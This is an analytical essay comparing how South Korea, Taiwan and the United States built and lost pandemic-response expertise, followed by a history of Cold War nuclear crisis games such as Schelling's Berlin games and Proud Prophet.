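The table combines accounts from Kim and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2020) with a capacity figure from *Response to COVID-19 in South Korea and implications for lifting stringent interventions*.

| Date in 2020 | What happened | Daily testing capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 January | The task force decides to test suspected patients for 31 known pathogens, and adds the general coronavirus test | |
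| 7 January | The first suspected patient arrives from China; every test is negative and she recovers | |
| 20 January | The agency confirms the first case, a traveller from Wuhan found at Incheon airport | |
| 24 January | All 18 regional public laboratories can now test | About 2,000 |
| 27 January | With four cases known, officials meet more than 20 companies at Seoul's railway station | |
| 4 February | The regulator approves the first commercial test, from Kogene Biotech | |
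| 7 February | 47 private medical institutions begin testing | About 3,000 |
| 12 February | The regulator approves a second test, from Seegene | |
| 20 February | Testing begins of about 9,000 members of a church in Daegu | |
| 9 March | 118 institutions can test | About 20,000 |

At the station, officials told the companies that emergency approval was coming and that they should hurry. Two days later the agency published its own testing method for them to work from. Private hospitals began testing ten days after the call for applications on 28 January, compared with about 60 days for Zika. The comparison is useful because the country, the law and the basic technology were the same, though Zika was a less pressing threat to South Korea. Park and colleagues caution that the process would have taken longer for a pathogen that needed a different kind of test, or in a country with no test makers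 of its own.

Lee Hyuk-min, who led the coronavirus task force of South Korea's laboratory medicine society, conceded that a test approved in a week is not as good as one that has had a year of trials. The government therefore checked early results against its own laboratories, and hospitals had to pass a proficiency test before they could begin. The United States found its first case at about the same time, but until 29 February its drug regulator approved only the national disease agency's test, some kits of which were faulty. The regulator argued that inaccurate tests would be worse than none. The American emergency declaration also subjected tests developed by hospitals and universities to more scrutiny than usual. South Korean officials had decided in 2016 how to relax the rules and still check quality, so in 2020 they did not have to work it out from scratch.

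### Taiwan's command centre

Taiwan already had part of its legal framework for epidemics when SARS arrived. *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* dates both the Communicable Disease Control Act and the merger of three bodies into a single disease agency to 1999. The same study counts 668 likely SARS cases and 181 deaths in 2003. In 2004 the government added a permanent national health command centre. Lin, Wu and Wu (2020) explain in *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* that the Act provides for a central platform to command and coordinate government agencies in an epidemic. In practice, this platform is the Central Epidemic Command Center, which the government activates for a particular disease.

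The centre brings together medical specialists and officials from across government. In 2020 the health minister, Chen Shih-chung, soon took charge of it and led its daily press conferences. Taiwan therefore had the decision-maker and the experts in one organisation, unlike Britain, where SAGE advises ministers who decide elsewhere. This arrangement lets the government act on advice faster, but it may also leave fewer outsiders well placed to question a decision.

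Taiwan's experts were at work before its command centre opened. On 31 December 2019 officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. Within a week the government had assembled a taskforce from several departments and a team of specialists in infectious disease, public health and laboratory science, according to *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*. *Effectiveness of Epidemic Preventive Policies and Hospital Strategies in Combating COVID-19 Outbreak* reports that two experts went to Wuhan in early January to observe the situation first-hand. On 15 January the disease agency put the new infection in the same legal category as MERS and Ebola. The command centre opened on 20 January, the day before Taiwan confirmed its first case, and coordinated more than 100 measures in its first 50 days.

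By 6 June 2020, Taiwan had 440 confirmed cases, most of them imported, and seven deaths (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19*). It had found no local case since 13 April.

### Memory, borders, surveillance and people

South Korea and Taiwan had both turned their memory of earlier outbreaks into laws and organisations, and both had used them since. Taiwan, for example, activated a command centre for swine flu in 2009. The simplest explanation for both results is that people remembered the last outbreak, and Lee Sang-won told Reuters of MERS, "It is engraved in our mind." But memory alone did not help South Korea in 2015. *Lessons Learned from Battling COVID-19* counts SARS and the 2009 flu pandemic, as well as MERS, among the outbreaks the country had handled poorly. In Taiwan, SARS was 17 years in the past by 2020.

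Border controls explain more of Taiwan's success than of South Korea's. *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation* reports that from 7 February Taiwan refused entry to foreign travellers who had been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau in the previous 14 days, and required its own residents returning from mainland China to quarantine at home. Such controls are easier for an island, but Britain is also an island, and its planners had assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus at the border. In South Korea the virus spread widely through the Daegu church, where about 40 per cent of members tested positive. Even so, new cases nationally fell from a peak of 909 a day to 87 on 18 March.

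Public tolerance of surveillance helped with tracing. South Korean officials could use location data and publish where patients had been. Taiwan monitored people in quarantine electronically and, from 27 January, used health insurance cards to flag patients' travel history, according to *Lessons learned from Taiwan’s response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. Many other countries might not have accepted this. But surveillance does not explain how South Korea had an approved test by 4 February, and the South Korean powers were a response to official secrecy during the 2015 MERS outbreak. Shin and Ki also describe "profound societal friction" over South Korea's restrictions, and legislators later limited what officials could publish about patients and required them to delete data they no longer needed.

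The role of individual officials is the hardest to isolate. Taiwan's vice-president in 2020, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during SARS. Jung Eun-kyeong, who led South Korea's disease agency, had worked on the MERS response. People with that experience know which questions to ask in the first week. The drop from 60 days to ten suggests that practised procedures also mattered, but some of the same people probably carried out both authorisations.

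A recent crisis seems to help preserve expertise in several ways. It leaves experienced people in their posts, makes legislators willing to pay, and provides a list of specific faults to fix, but that list is limited to the faults the last crisis exposed.

### Vaccines and Omicron

MERS spread mainly in hospitals and was over within months, so South Korea learned about tests, tracing and infection control from it, but little about buying vaccines. Shin and Ki show that legislators acted only during Covid-19 to create a legal basis for ordering vaccines still in development and to protect the officials who placed such orders from personal consequences. South Korea began vaccinating in February 2021, about two months after Britain, but had given 70 per cent of people a first dose by September. Taiwan was in a worse position when its first large outbreak began in May 2021. Only about 1 per cent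 of people had received a dose, and it relied partly on vaccines donated by Japan and the United States.

The Omicron variant then spread too fast for either system to contain. South Korea could run about 850,000 tests a day by February 2022 but still had an extensive Omicron wave. The government turned to home isolation and remote consultations, and ended social distancing in April. Between 2020 and 2023 the country recorded 34.6 million cases, equal to about two-thirds of its population, and 30,605 deaths. This rate of less than one death per thousand recorded cases fits Park and colleagues' argument that early testing gave time for vaccines to arrive. Taiwan's recorded deaths rose from about 850 at the end of 2021 to roughly 15,000 a year later.

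### Upkeep in 2025 and 2026

South Korea has continued to expand its preparations. The law now provides for 100 national investigators, up from 30, and the agency has five regional centres. In June 2026 Shin Do-kyung of the Korean news agency Newspim reported plans for a new system in which specialist infectious disease hospitals and designated local hospitals would take patients early in a pandemic, and more hospitals would join later. In July Shin reported that a single test covering the task force's five syndromes was due by December. Jhoo (2026), in *Preparing for next threat, Korea advances own mRNA vaccine*, reported that a domestic mRNA vaccine moved towards its second phase of trials the same month. Hospital staffing is a weaker point. Lim (2026), in *Regional hospital crisis deepens in Korea as staffing shortages persist*, found that hospitals outside the capital were still struggling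 in October to restore disrupted services.

There is less public evidence about Taiwan. The government closed the Covid-19 command centre in May 2023, as is meant to happen once an epidemic is over. Focus Taiwan's *Medical capacity reduction, internet slowdowns conclude civil resilience drills* (2026) describes a hospital exercise in August 2026, but this was part of civil defence drills and does not show whether officials and scientists could run an epidemic command centre again.

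On 1 June 2026 the press office of South Korea's disease agency held its first tabletop exercise on communicating with the public, using Ebola and bird flu scenarios. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement*, report that 11 of the 21 staff who took part had never worked on communication in an infectious disease crisis, a rare count of how much experience remains. Routine procedures such as briefings and handling press enquiries went smoothly, but the office had no standard staffing plan for each alert level, and its red team was two of its own managers. The exercise let the ten experienced staff pass on what they knew, and the office wrote it down.

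## The White House pandemic office, repeatedly closed and reopened

South Korea and Taiwan set up lasting organisations after bad outbreaks, and the United States tried to do the same after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. In 2016 it set up a pandemic team within the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates government departments on security matters and prepares options for the president. Two years later the White House merged the team into a larger unit.

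Earlier presidents had done much the same. Kenneth Bernard, who worked in the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations, wrote in 2018 that this was the third time an administration had downgraded disease and bioterrorism. *Dems Misconstrue Trump Budget Remarks* (2020), a FactCheck.org article, summarises his account, which covers the early rows of the table. The later rows draw mainly on Jacobson's *Biden restores White House office for global health security* (2021), NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, and a Think Global Health article by a former leader of the office that Congress created.

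| When | What happened | Staff, where known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | Bernard holds a health security post in the Clinton White House | |
| 2001 | The Bush administration abolishes the post | |
| 2002 | It restores the post after the September 11 and anthrax attacks | |
| 2009 | The Obama administration abolishes it again | |
| 2016 | Obama creates the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense | |
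| May 2018 | John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merges it with two other directorates | |
| January 2021 | Biden orders its return on the first day in office | |
| 2022 | Congress creates the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law | |
| 2024 | The new office is at its largest | 15, or more than 20, depending on the source |
| January 2025 | The second Trump administration inherits the office | 6 |
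| End of June 2025 | The last of them has left | 0 |
| July 2026 | The administration appoints a new head during an Ebola outbreak | 1, plus a specialist at the NSC |

Presidents of both parties closed these units, and each reopening followed an attack or an epidemic.

### What a White House team can do that a health agency cannot

The early response to Ebola in 2014 shows why the Obama White House wanted such a team. According to Just Security's *Lessons Ignored*, different parts of the NSC handled separate pieces of the problem. Federal policy on screening travellers had gaps, and several governors reacted by forcing medical workers returning from West Africa into quarantine. Obama then appointed Ron Klain to coordinate the response. Under the policy that followed, travellers from affected countries had to arrive at one of five airports, go through health screening, and stay in contact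 with a local health department for 21 days. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national disease agency, had to organise the screening, but it could not give orders to most of the other bodies involved. The aviation regulator had to deal with the airlines, border officers had to flag passengers, and state governments had to accept the arrangements.

Beth Cameron, a civil servant, was the first head of the directorate that made this arrangement permanent. In *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (The Washington Post, 2020), she describes reporting to a senior NSC response coordinator and to the president's advisers on national security and homeland security. Her staff followed outbreaks abroad and alerted decision-makers when one looked unusual. They tracked yellow fever in Angola, which threatened to use up the world's limited vaccine supply, and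 a rise in H7N9 bird flu in China.

A health agency has far more scientists to follow outbreaks than a White House team does. But when departments disagree, a former official told NOTUS, somebody has to "break the tie and say who's in charge". A White House team can do that only because other departments believe it speaks for the president, so its influence depends heavily on how much access its head has to the president and the president's closest advisers.

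### The 2016 playbook and the 2017 handover

National Security Council staff also wrote down what they had learned from Ebola in the 69-page *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* (2016). For each stage of an outbreak, it lists questions to ask, the agencies that can answer them, and decisions that may need to go to senior officials. One question is whether health workers have enough protective equipment. Officials should then ask what would signal that supplies are running out or, if there is already too little, whether to release equipment from the national stockpile. The playbook names new coronaviruses among the pathogens of most concern, and its options include social distancing and sending schoolchildren home. It also advises officials to plan early for emergency funding and to hold regular exercises.

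Obama's staff briefed the incoming administration on the playbook in 2017, but the new team never fully adopted it as strategy, according to Axios' *Road not taken* (2020). In March 2020 an NSC official called it "quite dated" and said that newer biodefence policies had superseded it, but that the plan in use applied its lessons. Politico's *Trump team failed to follow NSC’s pandemic playbook* found that the government was behind the playbook's timeline on detecting cases, securing extra money, and considering the Defense Production Act, which lets the government speed up industrial supply. Officials therefore knew of the playbook, but there is little public evidence that anyone worked through its questions that winter. Politico's comparison also doesn't show how much faster they would have moved if they had. The questions could have prompted officials to check the supply of tests, but would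 not have fixed a faulty test.

American law also requires an outgoing administration to hold a transition exercise with its successor. In January 2017, Obama's aides presented several scenarios to Trump's team. In one, a new influenza virus, H9N2, was overwhelming health systems in Asia and had begun to appear in California and Texas, according to the account republished by the Center for Presidential Transition. The Hill's *Obama officials walked Trump aides through global pandemic exercise in 2017* reports that the briefing warned of ventilator shortages and the need for a coordinated national response.

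Little of this seems to have lasted until 2020. Several current and former officials told Politico they did not remember much about the session, in a passage quoted by Hot Air's *Before Trump’s inauguration, a wargame* (2020). Some Obama aides thought many of their successors had attended as a formality. Even if the Trump officials had paid close attention, most of the lesson would have been lost, because about two-thirds of those who attended had left the White House by 2020.

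The Biden administration held a similar exercise in January 2025 that touched on avian flu (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Marco Rubio attended and was both secretary of state and national security adviser in 2026, so at least one participant could still use what the exercise had covered.

### Crimson Contagion

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a much larger rehearsal in 2019. Crimson Contagion was a series of events that ended with a four-day functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. Participants came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and the NSC. In the scenario, tourists fell ill in China with a new strain of H7N9 influenza and carried it home by air. The exercise began at a point in the scenario 47 days after the first American case, in Chicago, when forecasts were for 110 million illnesses,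 7.7 million people in hospital and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Like Exercise Cygnus in Britain, it started too late for anyone to practise containment.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes problems with authority, money, information and supplies:

- Federal plans put HHS in charge of the response, but it had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments.
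- HHS would need more than $10 billion in new funding immediately to secure vaccines and other medical supplies. Participants were unsure whether a pandemic could qualify for federal disaster aid, which would open a relief fund run by FEMA, the emergency management agency.
- HHS and the department that oversees FEMA each sent briefings for senior leaders to the NSC, and participants did not know which were official.
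- The country could not make enough masks, syringes, vaccines or treatments for itself, and imports would not fill the gap. Federal participants were also unclear how to use the Defense Production Act to relieve shortages.

In March 2020, James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Lucas (2020), in *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*, that the NSC would play only a minor part in a pandemic because HHS would take the lead. But HHS had just found that it could not lead other departments with the powers it had. Someone at the White House could have settled which briefing was official and who took orders from whom. Funding would have been harder to settle, because HHS would have had to ask Congress for it.

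HHS had a draft report by October 2019 and finished the final version in January 2020, when the country found its first Covid-19 case. According to HuffPost, the New York Times reported that the administration had done little about many of the lessons. Five months was too short to build a domestic mask industry, but the administration could have written a memo on who briefs the president in that time. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed the exercise, had asked the participants to write agreed solutions into their plans and procedures.

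### The argument over the 2018 merger

By March 2020 the closure of Cameron's old directorate had become an election issue. Cameron argued that there was no clear White House-led structure when the coronavirus emerged, and that the country "lost valuable time". She said a dedicated team would have pressed agencies to expand testing, prevent shortages of protective equipment and find more health workers. She conceded that the White House still had biological experts and that nobody could assess the full effect of closing the office.

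Tim Morrison, who took over the merged directorate in July 2018, replied three days later in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (Morrison, 2020). He wrote that Bolton combined three directorates because arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and biodefence overlapped. The NSC staff had quadrupled since the Clinton years to nearly 400, and officials of both parties thought it too large. Morrison's team later drafted the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy and coordinated the American response to Ebola in Congo. Morrison told Lucas that nobody had lost a position and that the merger shortened the reporting chain.

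The record mostly supports Morrison on staff numbers. An NSC spokesman said that the merger eliminated no director-level posts, and The Washington Post's fact-checkers also concluded that the staff slots had survived. Cameron has the better case on seniority. Her successor, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left in May 2018, and the White House did not fill the post again. CNN (2020) reported that the official who later had a similar remit had less authority than Ziemer. Morrison held a senior post, but it also covered arms control and weapons of mass destruction. Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser who was to lead the response to any biological crisis, had resigned in April 2018, and his latest successor was not on the coronavirus task force that Trump announced on 29 January 2020. The White House had kept many of its experts, but it had lost Ziemer and Bossert, the two senior people best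 placed to take the experts' warnings to the president.

It is much harder to establish whether this slowed the response. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had recommended restoring the directorate in November 2019, so the criticism was not only hindsight. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, told Congress that he would not necessarily call closing it a mistake, but that it would be nice to still have it. The merger should not be given too much weight, because one problem seen in Crimson Contagion was older. The presidential directive that let HHS lead without giving it the means to do so dates from November 2016, when Cameron was running the directorate, and the gap remained when the merger came 18 months later. A separate team might have got departments moving sooner in January 2020, but the directorate had not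 fixed the problem most likely to delay them while it existed.

### An office required by law

After Covid-19, Congress tried to stop presidents from closing the office. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 required the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general and physician who had been running the NSC's health security team, became its first director on 7 August 2023 and took over the White House teams for Covid-19 and mpox, according to AABB (2023). By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people across the White House worked on biological security, former officials said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

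The law did not keep the office staffed. Time reported in January 2025 that Friedrichs and the deputy director, both political appointees, were leaving. The office's 14 career staff were on temporary assignment from other agencies, and several were going back. The NSC, which might have taken over the work, was also shrinking. On 22 January the new national security adviser sent home about 160 NSC staff on loan from departments, according to Fortune's *Trump staff sends 160 national security aides home* (2025). Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, led a small remaining NSC team until he resigned in July 2025, which left both the office and the team empty.

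The White House then relied on a changing handful of people. According to former officials, they included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation Rand, and two CIA staff with little expertise in the field. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules on risky pathogen research within 180 days, but they took more than a year, a delay that a former official blamed on staff turnover. A revised policy on screening buyers of genetic material was due by August 2025 and had still not appeared in August 2026. A White House official said the administration was strengthening a screening policy that Biden's larger staff had left inadequate.

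In February 2020, Trump defended proposed cuts to health agencies by saying of expert staff, "When we need them, we can get them back very quickly." In July 2026, with Ebola spreading in Congo, his administration brought in Sara Brenner from HHS to lead the pandemic office and reappointed Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, to the NSC. Idowu's return shows that the government can sometimes get experts back, but former officials told NOTUS that two people, however capable, could not do the work of a full office.

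The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) cautions against treating every reorganisation as a decline. It argues that there was a case for combining the separate pandemic office's work with the rest of biodefence, which the NSC handled, but it objects to how few staff were left. Morrison had made a similar case for combining the teams in 2018, when most of the experts kept their jobs.

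The law therefore did more to preserve the office than to keep its experts. The 2022 office lost all its staff despite the law, while most of the 2016 directorate's posts survived the merger without one. The law may have made the office easier to revive, since Brenner could fill an existing post. It also made the vacancy easy to see, and KFF, a health policy research group, listed the director's post as vacant in its public tracker of government officials. The office was empty for about a year, compared with roughly seven years after the 2009 closure. But the White House also took only about a year to restore Bernard's old post after 2001, without such a law, and in both cases an emergency had occurred in the meantime.

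A stronger law might give the office permanent staff, so that most of them would not return to other agencies when the president changed. Congress would still find it hard to make a president listen to them. Before leaving in 2025, the office's staff gave the NSC a new outbreak playbook. A former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably looked at it since, but could not say how closely anyone was following it.

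## Nuclear crisis games for leaders and their advisers

Several people who attended the 2017 pandemic session with Obama's aides later remembered little of it. During the Cold War, American officials rehearsed nuclear crises much more intensively, sometimes for a whole weekend, in what they called political-military games. Participants in these games split into teams that act for rival governments and respond to each other's decisions, whereas participants in a tabletop exercise usually work together on one problem.

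Thomas Schelling, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military, devised some of the best-known crisis games in 1961. East Germany had just begun building the Berlin Wall, and the United States and the Soviet Union were in a dangerous dispute over West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, set out how the game would work in *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (1961), and his office sponsored the game.

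1. The organisers write a scenario, a story that brings the players to a point where some military step is imminent or already under way.
2. A Blue team acts for the American government and a Red team for the Soviet one, with no more than four people each. Each team writes a strategy: what it will do now, what it expects the other side to do, and how it would respond to each possibility. Both teams write at the same time.
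3. A control team puts the two strategies together and works out where they would lead by some later date. It also decides what other countries do and adds accidents. Red and Blue get separate reports, because their intelligence services would have told them different things.
4. The teams write new strategies from that point. Four rounds take two days.
5. Each team then sees all of the other's papers, and Red, Blue and Control separately judge how the crisis would probably have ended.
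6. Everyone meets to discuss it.

The second step takes the most effort. A Blue player who wants to send a convoy to Berlin also has to write down what the convoy should do if East German soldiers block the road, and how Blue thinks the Soviet leaders would interpret the move.

According to Nitze's memo, the game could not predict events or test a policy, and a single run would prove little. Players were to work out what each side could do rather than imitate what it would do. Since the main benefit was to the participants, officials could not usefully delegate the game.

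### Who played in 1961

The Hoover Institution's archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game* (1961) lists one game from 8 to 11 September and another at Camp David, the president's country retreat, from 29 September to 1 October. The players came from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department. Nitze had proposed inviting a senior group that included McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser; Bundy's deputy, Walt Rostow; the former secretary of state Dean Acheson; and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. They may not all have come, but Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, names Kissinger as a player. Nitze gave the event a cover title, "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning", because news of it could have been very damaging that month.

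Schneider describes a typical ending, close to the status quo, with some conventional fighting, no nuclear war, and both teams convinced that they had won. In 1986, Schelling told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he had expected it to be easy to write scenarios that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The control team fed the players false information about each other to provoke them, but this rarely worked. Schelling thought that senior American officials were too cautious to act recklessly even in a game, and that they assumed Soviet leaders were much the same.

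The games also taught practical lessons. Schelling recalled that speed often mattered more than the size of the force: if a platoon could not reach the scene within 24 hours, the job would need a company, and if the company took 72 hours, the job would need an even larger force.

### Advice in the Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 aides told Kennedy that a spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He called together about a dozen advisers, who became known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. They included Dean Rusk, the secretary of state; Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense; Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother; and Bundy and Nitze. The committee was new, but most of its members would have advised the president anyway, and many had worked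 together on Berlin over the previous year.

Kennedy kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days, which gave his advisers time to change their minds. Many leaned at first towards bombing the missile sites. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine.

Some evidence suggests that crisis games shaped this advice, but it is thin. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik 2019) repeats a remark by Pentagon official John McNaughton, made during the missile crisis, that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". McNaughton was referring to games that Schelling had developed a few months earlier at Rostow's request. Schneider goes further, saying that the players took the lessons of Camp David straight into the missile crisis, but she does not identify a decision that would have been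 different without those lessons.

The blockade looks like a move from one of the games. Schelling described players trying to leave the next dangerous step to the other side, and a line of warships left Soviet captains to decide whether to sail through it. But blockades are much older than Schelling, and the armed forces already had plans for military action against Cuba. The people on Nitze's list also disagreed in 1962. Acheson argued for an air strike, and Bundy favoured one for part of the first week. If the games influenced them, it was probably by getting them used to thinking several moves ahead, which is hard to trace in the record of a meeting.

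The most useful advice came from Llewellyn Thompson, who had not been on the list. He had been ambassador in Moscow until that summer and knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, well enough to have stayed at his country house. On 26 October Khrushchev offered privately to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day Moscow broadcast a tougher message, also demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy doubted that Khrushchev would go back to the first offer. Thompson told the president directly that he disagreed, arguing that Khrushchev cared most about being able to say he had saved Cuba.

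Kennedy's reply took up the first offer. That evening Robert Kennedy also told the Soviet ambassador, in confidence, that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. The following day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw. Kennedy had offered both things, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the promise not to invade would have been enough. But Thompson had kept open an option that Kennedy was close to giving up on. He could do this because he knew Khrushchev and had enough standing to contradict a president. A Red team of American officials could supply only American ideas of what a Soviet leader might want.

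### Berlin plans and improvisation

Kennedy's advisers feared that Khrushchev would answer a blockade of Cuba with a move against West Berlin, and they already had extensive written plans for Berlin. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) contrasts a 1961 Joint Chiefs of Staff report on the main nuclear war plan, which would have caused enormous destruction, with a White House memorandum from the same year that set out political and military actions over Berlin step by step, in the hope of avoiding general war. NATO had its own Berlin contingency plans, which the historian Sean Maloney sees as forerunners of the alliance's later strategy of flexible response. Nitze led an ExComm group on Berlin during the crisis, so the people who knew these plans were at hand.

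Khrushchev did not move against Berlin, so the missile crisis never tested the plans. A game had given some reason to doubt them. American, British, French and German players spent two and a half days trying out an agreement that a crisis would go through stages, with decisions settled in advance for each one. Schelling told WGBH that everybody concluded they had argued about which stage they were in instead of what to do next. Any playbook with trigger points could lead to the same problem.

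Kennedy improvised much of his response to the Cuban missile crisis, including ExComm itself, the reply to Khrushchev's two messages and the secret promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Washington and Moscow had no hotline, and messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. Luck also mattered. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) built a mathematical model of the crisis based on Schelling's theory of brinkmanship. By their estimates, it came very close to the brink of nuclear war. The peaceful ending is therefore weak evidence that the advisers were well prepared.

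### Proud Prophet

Schelling had wanted to run a superpower crisis exercise under Kennedy, but McNamara opposed it. He got another chance in November 1981, when he met Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, David Jones. The meeting led to Proud Prophet, a top secret game held in the summer of 1983. Frank Jones, a former Pentagon official, reconstructed the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, published in February 2026.

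The game was meant to test existing war plans, particularly NATO's, under the stress of a crisis and to have the defense secretary and the chairman learn from it themselves. Preparation took a year and a half. Play began on 13 June and ran around the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people took part, including members of the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department. The Red team followed Soviet war plans as American specialists understood them. The Blue team followed NATO's actual doctrine and a modified but realistic version of the American nuclear war plan. Schelling ran the control team.

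Weinberger and John Vessey, Jones's successor, reportedly made the final decisions for Blue. Weinberger thought that players would behave differently if they knew this, and that a leak might alarm the Soviet Union. Phillip Karber, who ran Weinberger's strategy group, and Ray Sitton, a retired air force general, therefore stood in for the two men.

The game began with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet-led forces then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons against NATO airfields. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells. American planners had assumed this would make the Soviet side stop, but it replied in kind. Both sides moved on to larger weapons and then to strikes on military bases, which also hit nearby cities. Each side explained itself over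 a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered the massive strike that NATO doctrine prescribed as the last stage. According to Paul Bracken, who kept a record of the game, about half a billion people died in the first exchanges, and at least as many again would have died of radiation and starvation.

Bracken holds that the game shook senior leaders. In his account, Weinberger and Vessey abandoned several strategic ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching on warning of an attack, and the administration spoke more moderately about nuclear war. Others have repeated the claim. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), for example, credits the game with contributing to a shift in American policy.

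The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* is more cautious. Censors removed most of the after-action report before releasing it, and it is not known whether or when Weinberger told Reagan about the game. Accounts of the game come largely from Bracken and Karber, who both worked on it. What is known about later war plans also fits the claim poorly. Limited nuclear options became available only in the late 1980s, because Weinberger insisted on them, which would be odd if he had concluded in 1983 that limited strikes could not stay limited. Reagan also had no real option to launch while under attack until later in the decade.

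The change of tone could also have other explanations. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and from 1985 he had a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan's administration also came to take Soviet fears of an American first strike more seriously, after initially dismissing them. Weinberger may well have learned a lot from Proud Prophet, but the public record does not show that the game changed American strategy.

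Vivid games do not always change minds. From 1962 to 1967, officials played a series of games about the Vietnam War, called Sigma, that correctly predicted how much discontent the war would cause at home. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that the games did not matter, even though they had everything needed to do so.

### Why players held back

Proud Prophet ended in catastrophe, but in most of the earlier games whose records scholars can read, officials would not use nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) examined the declassified records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972, including how players explained their reluctance. They cited fear of retaliation in 12 games, the lack of military need in nine, damage to reputation in eight, ethical objections in three, and the wish not to set a precedent in one. Senior officials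 were also more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s.

In his review, Jan Ludvik admires the material but questions what it can prove. He finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. The published descriptions of the scenarios are also very short, and one is little more than "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is hardly surprising that the players did not use nuclear weapons. The result of a game called DETEX is harder to dismiss, because its organisers had tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and as safe to use as possible, and the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

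These results can be roughly reconciled with Proud Prophet. Players in the Berlin games could devise any strategy that suited their side's aims, while Blue's players in 1983 were testing a doctrine in which nuclear escalation was the next step once the front began to give way. Their game is therefore better evidence about the doctrine than about how reckless Weinberger was. The choice of players also affects the outcome. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes RAND's first games in the 1950s, in which the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back.

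However a game is designed, its players know that nobody will die. Ludvik notes that decision-makers might behave differently for that reason, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Some may take risks out of curiosity, while others may be more careful than in real life because colleagues and superiors are watching and no angry public is demanding revenge. Fatigue and time pressure are easier to reproduce, and Proud Prophet's organisers went to great lengths to do so.

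Organisers may also leave out politics, sometimes on purpose. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2024) ran games in which players acted as operational commanders who could recommend using nuclear weapons. It minimised political factors to concentrate on military ones, and did not estimate how likely nuclear use was. That is a reasonable way to study a campaign, but a president would spend much of a real crisis on the political factors. *Politically Unthinkable* argues more broadly that the scenarios behind nuclear strategy tend to skip the political difficulty of using nuclear weapons first.

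### Presidents and their stand-ins

In March 1982, the year before Proud Prophet, the Pentagon held a five-day command-post exercise called Ivy League 82. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former CIA director, played the vice-president. Reagan visited the players in the White House Situation Room on the first day and telephoned them from his ranch on the last. Richard Stilwell, a senior Pentagon official, had argued that Reagan's involvement would add realism and educate him for his role in a crisis. The formal invitation asked Reagan to spend half an hour watching the decision to launch.

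Reagan needed the education, as he had received his first full briefing on the nuclear war plans only three days before the exercise, on 26 February 1982, more than a year after taking office. Richard Nixon had received his within days of his inauguration. Reagan was not alone in finding the subject hard. In a linked exercise on presidential succession, the health secretary, Richard Schweiker, had trouble following the war plan briefing, although he had served on the armed services committees of both houses of Congress.

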